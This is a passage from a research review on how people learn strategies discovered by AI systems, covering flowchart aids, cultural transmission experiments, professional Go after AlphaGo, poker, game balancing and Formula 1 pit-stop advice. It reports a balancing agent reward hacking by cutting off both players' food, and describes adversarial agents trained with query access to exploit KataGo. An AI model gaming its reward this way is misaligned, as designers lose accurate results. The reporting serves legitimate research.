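| Constant, no aid | 119 | 33.5% | 54.0% | 4.00 | 6.20 |
| All versions, feedback | 440 | 34.9% | 49.8% | 14.25 | 20.10 |

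In the increasing and constant versions, the flowcharts raised scores significantly compared with no aid and with feedback. In the decreasing version, neither difference was significant (p = 0.14 and p = 0.94). People tend to look at immediate rewards first, which is already a good strategy in that version, so they had little to learn from the flowchart.

The agreement figures overstate how well people learned the strategies, because the researchers told people with flowcharts to follow them and paid them bonuses for doing so. The scores are better evidence, since the flowchart groups scored higher even though only the people without flowcharts earned bonuses for their scores. Even a strategy short enough to print can be hard to follow. In the constant version, only about a quarter of the people with the flowchart reached 80% agreement, despite long training in using flowcharts.

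People also had the flowchart in front of them throughout the test, so these experiments show that flowcharts work as decision aids, but not that people remember or understand the strategies. Retesting the same people without the flowchart would have shown whether they did.

The comparison with feedback is weaker than it sounds, because the feedback was about which way the monkey went, while the flowchart was about which rewards to reveal. A player could click carelessly, guess the right way by luck and still receive "Good job!" The feedback groups improved over the ten rounds but never overtook the flowchart groups. It would be fairer to compare the flowchart with a tutor who commented on each click.

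### Passing a strategy from person to person

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, studied whether a strategy persists after the machines that found it are gone. They gave people only recorded moves to watch and copy, without teaching them a concept or rule.

Players had ten moves in a network of 12 nodes joined by links worth between −50 and 400 points each. They could see only the links from their current node. They could reach the 400-point links only by first taking at least three 50-point losses. A player who avoided losses could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points, while one who accepted three losses could earn 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

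The better strategy, which is to accept losses, looks bad for most of the game. After three moves, the player who accepts losses has −150 points and the cautious player has 600. The player who accepts losses takes the lead only on the seventh move, with 1,450 points against 1,400.

Brinkmann and colleagues used Q-learning to train a small neural network on this task. It received the same information about the links as a person but played 20,000 episodes across 1,000 of the task's networks, which took about five minutes. It first learned to avoid losses and later switched to accepting them.

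The experiment had 1,155 participants in 30 populations. Each population had five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were trained machines, and in the other 15 all the players were human.

People in the first generation practised alone on six networks, then recorded their moves on four more. People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a machine. For each of four networks, they watched that player's moves, repeated them and then tried the network themselves. They then recorded their own moves on new networks for the next generation.

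In all 15 populations with machines, at least one person in the second generation learned the better strategy. In nine, people used it in every later generation, and in the other six it died out. Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered it, and four others learned it from that person.

Most people (86.7%) chose the player with the highest score. In the second generation of the populations with machines, 90% chose a machine. By the last generation, everyone in those populations had learned through a chain of teachers that led back to a machine.

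Brinkmann and colleagues classified populations by their best performers, so a population could count as preserving the strategy even if many of its members did not use it. In the populations with machines, between about 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation described the strategy in writing, compared with almost nobody in the human-only populations. Their scoring advantage over the human-only populations shrank by nearly half, from about 405 points in the second generation to about 229 in the last.

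How learners were matched with teachers helps explain the losses. When three of the eight players are machines, a random choice of five includes at least one machine 55 times out of 56. If only one person in a later generation uses the strategy, each learner has a three-in-eight chance of not seeing that person, and a few failures to learn can then end the chain.

### Three conditions for lasting adoption

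Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's strategy can change human practice for good only under three conditions:

- People rarely find the strategy by themselves.
- People can learn it and pass it on.
- People can see that it works better than the alternatives.

The researchers designed the experiment to meet all three. In pilot studies, people found the simpler strategies without help, while strategies that needed long, precise sequences of moves were too hard to learn. The researchers also removed the roughly 9% of networks in which always taking the largest immediate reward beat always taking losses. The result of nine out of 15 therefore shows that lasting adoption can happen under favourable conditions, but not how common it is.

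Brinkmann and colleagues varied the conditions in a simulation with 20 generations of 20 agents. Five of the agents in the early stage were "machines", which could explore more and had less bias against the better strategy. If each attempt at this strategy has a 1% chance of success, a simulated human that makes ten trials and spends 1% of them on the strategy has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A machine that makes 1,000 trials and spends half of them on the strategy has a more than 99% chance.

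With such machines, simulated humans adopted strategies that they would almost never have found otherwise. More exploration and less bias helped. Strategies failed to spread or last when they were hard to transmit, when agents paid little attention to differences in performance, or when rewards were so noisy that the best teacher was hard to identify.

These results support the three conditions only within the model. The model assumes that an agent who acquires the better strategy uses it, whereas a person may give it up after the first loss. The human experiment did not vary how hard the strategy was to find, how hard it was to learn or how clear its benefit was. Repeating the experiment with three groups of networks, each breaking a different condition, would test the conditions on people.

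The experiment also had no group in which a human expert demonstrated the strategy. In the one human-only population where somebody had discovered it by the second-to-last generation, half of the last generation learned it. This single case suggests that the demonstration matters more than whether a person or a machine gives it. The machines' contribution was to find the strategy, but people had much less chance to find it themselves, since those in the first generation had six practice networks and the machine had 20,000 episodes. More practice might help people, although Brinkmann and colleagues found no significant sign that practice made people less likely to avoid losses.

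### Examples, rules and demonstrations

The three studies passed on strategies in different forms and tested different kinds of learning:

| | AlphaZero's concepts | AI-Interpret | Network game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people received | About four worked puzzles per concept | A flowchart | Recorded moves on four networks |
| Who put the strategy into words | Nobody fully | The researchers, from a formula | Some of the learners |
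| Help during the test | No | Yes | No |
| Comparison group | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main measure | Agreement with AlphaZero | Agreement and score | Score |

Teaching by example preserved the detail of AlphaZero's plans, and it may be the only practical way to teach a concept that has no name. It also demands a lot of the learner, which is partly why Schut and colleagues chose world-class players.

Flowcharts need less inference, so ordinary online participants could use them after a short introduction. But like the formulas that Sequeira and colleagues extracted from StarCraft games, they are limited to a vocabulary that somebody chose in advance.

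Teaching by demonstration requires no vocabulary for the strategy and no access to the machine's internals. It worked in the network game because the useful pattern, early losses followed by large gains, was easy to see in ten moves and appeared in every network. Learners could also use the score to decide whom to copy. A single chess move such as Qc1 provides no easily visible pattern and no such score. Its benefit appears many moves later, and the grandmasters had to rely on AlphaZero's evaluation that White was better.

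The studies therefore differ in more than the form of teaching, so their results can't show which form is best. The network game would be a good way to test this because its strategy can be stated in one sentence: accept early losses to reach the largest rewards. Brinkmann and colleagues collected written strategies from every participant but did not pass them on. An experiment could give some learners the written strategies, some the recorded moves and some both. This would show how much the written strategies add, and whether they preserve a strategy in populations that lose it when they learn from demonstrations alone.

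## Evidence from professional play, game design and sport

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind described AlphaGo's algorithm in an article but did not release the program. Professionals could not practise with a program stronger than themselves until February 2017, when an update to the public program Leela came out. Archives hold the moves of most professional games, so researchers can compare play before and after these events, though without a clean control group.

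### Better moves after 2016

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game. Their judge was KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. In each position KataGo chose its own move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's:

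decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

Decision quality is scored by subtracting from 100 the gap in win rate between KataGo's move and the player's. If KataGo's move wins 52% of the time and the player's wins 49%, the player's decision scores 97. KataGo simulated 10,000 game patterns for each decision, or 58 billion in all. Decision quality changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

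The researchers measured each game's novelty by finding the first move that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the archive. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that first differs at move 10 scores 50. The index tends to fall over time because the growing archive contains more openings, but it jumped after the new programs appeared.

Before 2016, the first new move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the move number. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. The gap narrowed to 0.09 points, but new moves were still no better than others on average.

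Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional Go games from 2015 to 2019 (749,190 moves). They evaluated the moves with Leela Zero, a successor to Leela. Before Leela's release, professionals' moves gave a win rate that was, on average, 2.47 percentage points lower than Leela Zero's choices. After the release, the gap was 0.756 points smaller, or about 30%. Players also made fewer moves that cut their chance of winning by 10 points or more.

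Professional tournaments forbid programs during play, so players must have learned something beforehand. Choi and colleagues had no data on who practised with programs, so they used age as a rough substitute. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, although the two groups had played about equally well before. Younger players may also differ in other ways, such as how much they study.

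### Copying, practice and the choice of judge

Players may simply have memorised the programs' openings. A later paper, *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), examined standard patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in one corner of the board. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of those played. After Leela's release, the top four made up as much as 37%, and one pattern that professionals had almost never played reached 18.7%. The sum of the squared shares, a standard index of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

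Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on later moves, as they would if they had prepared the patterns at home. They clearly did a good deal of copying.

Shin and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot explain all of the improvement. When they excluded the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the quality of the remaining moves still rose. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any recorded game. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

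These tests rule out pure copying of KataGo's first choices, but not looser kinds of memorisation. If a player memorised another program's top choice and KataGo ranked that move second, the tests would count it as the player's own idea. A position can also be new as a whole but contain a familiar corner. Four corner patterns of eight moves each total 32 moves, so players could still be reproducing prepared patterns well after move 20. This would also explain how novelty and concentration could rise together, because players reached positions not in the historical record earlier in the game, but many of them did so by playing the same few patterns.

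Differences between players are some evidence against copying as the main cause of the improvement. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. But in the earlier study by Choi and colleagues, weaker players improved more. If copying had produced most of the improvement, the players who copied most should have improved most. However, the strongest players also had less room to improve.

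Another possibility is that the programs were better practice tools. Professionals used to learn from books, old games and discussions after matches, none of which could measure how bad a mistake was. A program shows the chance of winning after every move, and the world's top-ranked player in 2020 described studying these numbers as his new way of learning. Players could use this feedback to correct their own errors without adopting any of the machine's strategies. The timing fits this explanation, because move quality stayed roughly level for almost a year after AlphaGo's victory and rose once players could use Leela. But the match gave players only five games to study, which may have been too few to learn AlphaGo's strategies from.

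The choice of scoring program could also exaggerate the improvement. The first study by Choi and colleagues scored moves with Leela Zero, which South Korea's national team also used for training. Players who had merely picked up its preferences would get better scores, even if their moves were no more effective against people. The rise also appeared when KataGo scored the moves, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation, but both programs learned largely by self-play and may share some preferences. Choi and colleagues also found that better-scoring moves led to more wins, so the scores do measure something useful.

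Copying probably explains much of the change in the corners, and feedback could explain the drop in serious mistakes, but no study has measured how much each contributed. The players received only moves and win rates, not extracted strategies, and had to work out the ideas behind the moves themselves.

### What experts say they adopted

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, most of them directly from the researchers involved. In one, taken from an interview, David Silver of DeepMind says that during 40 days of self-play AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, rediscovered the corner patterns that people use, then abandoned some of them for patterns of its own. He says that professionals now study those new patterns and play them in top competitions. The statistics on corner patterns support him at least in part, since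 they show that professionals dropped old patterns for new ones after strong programs appeared.

Noam Brown led the team that built Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em poker in 2017. With $100 in the pot, Brown says, people usually bet between $25 and $100, whereas Libratus sometimes bet about $10,000. A simple calculation shows why such a bet is hard to answer. If the pot is P and the bet is B, a player who calls risks B to win P + B. On the last round of betting, calling breaks even if the caller wins this share of the time:

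B / (P + 2B)

A player who calls a $50 bet into a $100 pot must win 25% of the time to break even. For a $10,000 bet into the same pot, the figure is almost 50%. The same percentage is also the share of bets that should be bluffs if the opponent is to gain nothing by always calling or always folding. If someone copied the large bets but never bluffed, opponents would soon fold every time.

According to Brown, unusually large bets were one of the main things the professionals said they would use more after the match, and they have since become much more common in high-stakes games. Good players had long avoided them because bad players often bet everything for no reason. The size of the bet is easy to copy, but the strategy also depends on when to use it and with which hands. At the end of each day, Brown's team gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held, which was unusually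 good material for working this out, but they still lost.

Experts may also understand a machine's strategy and choose not to use it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player, played against Diplodocus, Meta's agent for a version of the game without messages. Diplodocus often abandoned territory that people would defend and moved into areas that were easier to hold. Zijlstra now does this more often when under attack, and says it helped him match the agent's results for much of one tournament. But he does not use its full opening for Germany, which relies on France not attacking. He suspects it would improve his average result, but he dislikes the risk of throwing away a game he could have done well in. Some of the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess puzzles also considered its move and rejected it.

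These accounts show that experts can adopt a machine's ideas selectively. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because Dharna and colleagues chose them for their surprising content, and most come from people who worked on the systems. Researchers could check Brown's claim by comparing bet sizes in poker records from before and after 2017.

### An opponent trained to find a weakness

A machine can also find a strategy that works only against other machines. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an agent, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started with random weights, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. As it improved, the researchers moved it to later KataGo checkpoints and let KataGo search more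 positions before each move. They needed to query KataGo's network but not see its weights.

The first adversary exploited the way games of Go end. A game ends when both players pass, and the usual scoring rules for computer Go give no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. The adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under these rules. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing time used to train KataGo.

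Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. This blocked the trick without making KataGo noticeably weaker. But when they repeated the training, a second adversary found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to save from capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 95.7% of games. It won 72% even when the unprotected KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

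Both adversaries lose to amateurs, so their strategies reveal a fault in KataGo rather than a better way to play Go. Investigators would be unlikely to find such a fault in KataGo's games against itself, because self-play tends to correct the weaknesses it exposes. Training an opponent can therefore help investigators find trigger conditions that nobody thought to test, as long as they can run many games against the agent.

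Human experts learned the ring strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman Go programs consistently. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a matching move in a puzzle, because the players had to carry out a whole plan against an opponent that replied. The strategy is also easier to learn than most of AlphaZero's chess concepts, because its aim fits in one sentence and players know immediately that it has worked when they capture a large group.

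Versions of KataGo with extra training against the attack kept the same basic weakness, which shows that KataGo's estimates can be badly wrong in some positions. These errors probably have little effect on the scores that Shin and colleagues calculated, because a large ring is unlikely to form and be captured in the first 60 moves of a professional game.

### Agents that play a game and agents that adjust it

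Game designers want to know whether one side or one plan wins too often. One way to find out is to let agents play and see what they exploit. Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek agents exposed a flaw in the simulator when the seekers learned to ride on boxes. *Level the Level* (Rupp and Eckert, 2025) mentions a method by Beau and Bakkes (2016) that simulates many games to estimate the effect of each action and find imbalances.

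Another approach uses an agent or a search program to change the game itself, with simulated games as the measure of fairness. Rupp, Eberhardinger and Eckert (2025), in *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to do this on maps of 6 × 6 tiles. Two players search for food and water, and the first to collect five pieces of food, or the last to survive, wins. At each step, the balancing agent can swap two tiles. A program then plays the new map 14 times, and the agent receives the reward

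reward = |w_before − 0.5| − |w_after − 0.5| + bonus

Here w is the first player's win rate, and the agent gets the bonus only if the players win equally often. If a swap reduces the first player's wins from 12 of 14 to 9 of 14, the reward is 5/14 − 2/14, or about 0.21.

The trained agent balanced 68.0% of the initially unfair maps, using at most eight changes. Hill climbing, which tries random swaps and reverses those that make the balance worse, balanced 59.6%. These percentages probably overstate how many maps are fair, because 14 games are a small sample. Ignoring draws, a perfectly fair map gives a 7–7 split 21% of the time, and a map on which one player wins 60% of games gives one 16% of the time. The agent also stops at the first even split, which favours lucky results. Hill climbing benefits from the same luck, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than either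 percentage.

Compared with random swaps, the agent most strongly favoured exchanging food for stone, followed by food for water. Stone blocks a player's path, so replacing food with stone removes a resource and can cut off the route to others. A designer could use these preferences to decide which tiles to place most carefully.

Rupp and Eckert extended the method to players with different abilities. The standard player faced one of four others, and the aim was still an equal number of wins:

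| Opponent of the standard player | Balanced by trained agent | Balanced by hill climbing |
|---|---|---|
| Can walk over rock | 80.4% | 46.1% |
| Needs four pieces of food | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Needs three pieces of food | 57.9% | 35.2% |
| Can act only every second turn | 56.5% | 24.6% |

Larger differences in ability were harder to offset by moving tiles. In some cases, the agent cut both players off from the food, so neither could win. This was reward hacking, because the reward counted every draw as balanced. Designers therefore need to look at the maps as well as the win rates.

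*RuleSmith* (2026) adjusts a game's rules instead of its map. It uses a small strategy game in which an Empire with farmers and soldiers fights Nomads with cavalry. Twelve numbers, such as the cost of a unit and the damage it does, define the rules, with about 19 billion possible combinations. Two language models play each side from a written rulebook and short strategy guides, without any training on the game. The score to minimise is

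loss = |E − 0.5| + |N − 0.5| + 0.5D

where E, N and D are the shares of Empire wins, Nomad wins and draws. A 60–40 split without draws gives a loss of 0.2. After each batch of 16 to 64 games, a statistical model estimates the loss for combinations that nobody has tried and picks a promising one to test next.

With the default rules, the Empire won 11.3% of 300 games. With one optimised set of rules, it won 47.6% of 500, and three further runs of the optimiser produced rules that gave it 49.3% to 52.7%. But the balance depends heavily on the players. Rules tuned for two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model gave a 51–49 split. When a 2-billion-parameter model played the Empire against the larger one, the split was 24–76.

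When three people played 60 games against each other, the Empire won 53.3%, which is consistent with a fair game but also with a true win rate from about 41% to 65%. The three players beat the larger model in 48 of 60 games, so stronger players may still find a strategy that breaks the balance.

Neither the level-balancing work nor *RuleSmith* recovers the players' strategies. Both optimise a win rate, but a game with an even win rate can still be dull if each side has only one plan worth playing. The players in the level-balancing studies followed a script that sent them to the nearest food, so their strategy was known from the start. *RuleSmith*'s players are language models, which play less predictably, but it uses only the results of their games to choose the rules. A designer could apply methods for recorded play, such as Vadakattu and colleagues' alignment, to games from before and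 after an adjustment. This would show whether the new rules had weakened a dominant strategy or just given the other side one too.

### When to change tyres

Formula 1 teams need advice on what to do next within fixed rules. On each lap, a team decides whether its driver should stay on the track or stop for new tyres. Soft tyres are faster at first but wear out sooner. In dry conditions, each driver must use at least two types of tyre. A driver loses less time by stopping when an accident brings out the safety car, because everyone else has to slow down.

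Méndez and Thraves (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision Support for Formula 1 Pit-Stop Strategy*, trained agents for eight circuits in a simulator fitted to data from real races. They first removed rivals and chance events, which made it possible to calculate the best strategy exactly. If each lap on a set of tyres adds β seconds to the next lap time, a stint of j laps on new tyres loses

β × j(j − 1)/2

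seconds to wear. With their estimate of 0.1171 for the hardest tyre in Bahrain, 40 laps on one set lose about 91 seconds, while two stints of 20 laps lose about 45. Changing tyres halfway is therefore worthwhile if the stop costs less than about 47 seconds. The exact method compares all such plans, including different types of tyre.

On average, the best of five PPO training runs for each circuit produced a policy less than a second slower than the optimum. The median run produced one that was two to three seconds slower than the optimum. A team that relied on a single run could therefore get noticeably worse advice.

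The full simulation has 20 drivers, overtaking and safety cars. The exact method updates its plan every lap, but it is no longer optimal in this setting because it doesn't account for rivals and can't predict safety cars. PPO finished 0.33 positions ahead of it on average. In replays of the 2024 races, with the rivals' stops and the safety cars fixed as they happened, PPO's lead was 0.49 positions.

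PPO also finished 0.66 positions ahead of the drivers' actual strategies in these replays, but this is weaker evidence that it would have beaten the teams in reality. The simulator placed the actual strategies an average of 0.94 positions higher than the drivers had really finished, an error larger than PPO's lead. Méndez and Thraves therefore compared PPO with the simulated results of those strategies, but rivals in a replay still can't respond to a changed strategy. In Belgium, the driver's actual strategy did better than every method.

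For use by strategists, Méndez and Thraves turned the policy into a tool for comparing actions. The program tries each of the four options on the current lap (three types of tyre or no stop), then lets the policy make the remaining decisions. It does this 500 times per option and shows the spread of final positions. In one example from Saudi Arabia, the driver is sixth on soft tyres when a safety car comes out on lap 7:

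| Action | Average championship points |
|---|---|
| Change to medium tyres | 12.13 |
| Change to hard tyres | 0.54 fewer (±0.33) |
| Change to new soft tyres | 2.05 fewer (±0.40) |
| Stay on the track | 2.23 fewer (±0.46) |

A strategist shown only the recommendation of medium tyres would not know how close the second option, hard tyres, is. Seeing how all the options compare, a strategist with a reason to prefer hard tyres, such as a weather forecast that the simulator lacks, can tell that they are only slightly worse than mediums, while staying out is much worse. The last two options do badly because they lead to another stop later, probably without the advantage of a safety car.

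The table contains estimates of Q(s, a), the quantity that Amir and Amir used to select important moments. The gap between the estimates for the best and worst actions, 2.23 points here, could therefore help a team choose which laps to review after a race. But the program does not output the policy's strategy as a rule, so a strategist would have to infer one, such as "stop when the safety car comes out", from many laps and races.

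The comparison can also reveal mistakes in the policy. In Bahrain, the policy recommended that Fernando Alonso change to hard tyres from lap 35, but he stopped on lap 41. In the simulations, staying out was better on laps 35 and 36, while changing to hard tyres was better than staying out on laps 39 and 40, though medium tyres would have been better still on lap 40. Because the same policy makes all the later decisions in these simulations, its faults can also distort the comparison.

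Across the eight races, the policy agreed with the teams on 94% of laps. This is weak evidence about strategy, because neither stopped on most of those laps. In a 50-lap race with two stops, a rule of never stopping would agree with the team on 96% of laps. The 28 laps on which they disagreed are more informative. In the simulations, the policy's choice was clearly better on seven of these (by 0.73 points on average) and the team's on five (by 0.23 on average), with no clear difference on the rest. Méndez and Thraves have not tested the tool with working strategists, so it is unknown whether seeing these comparisons would improve strategists' decisions.
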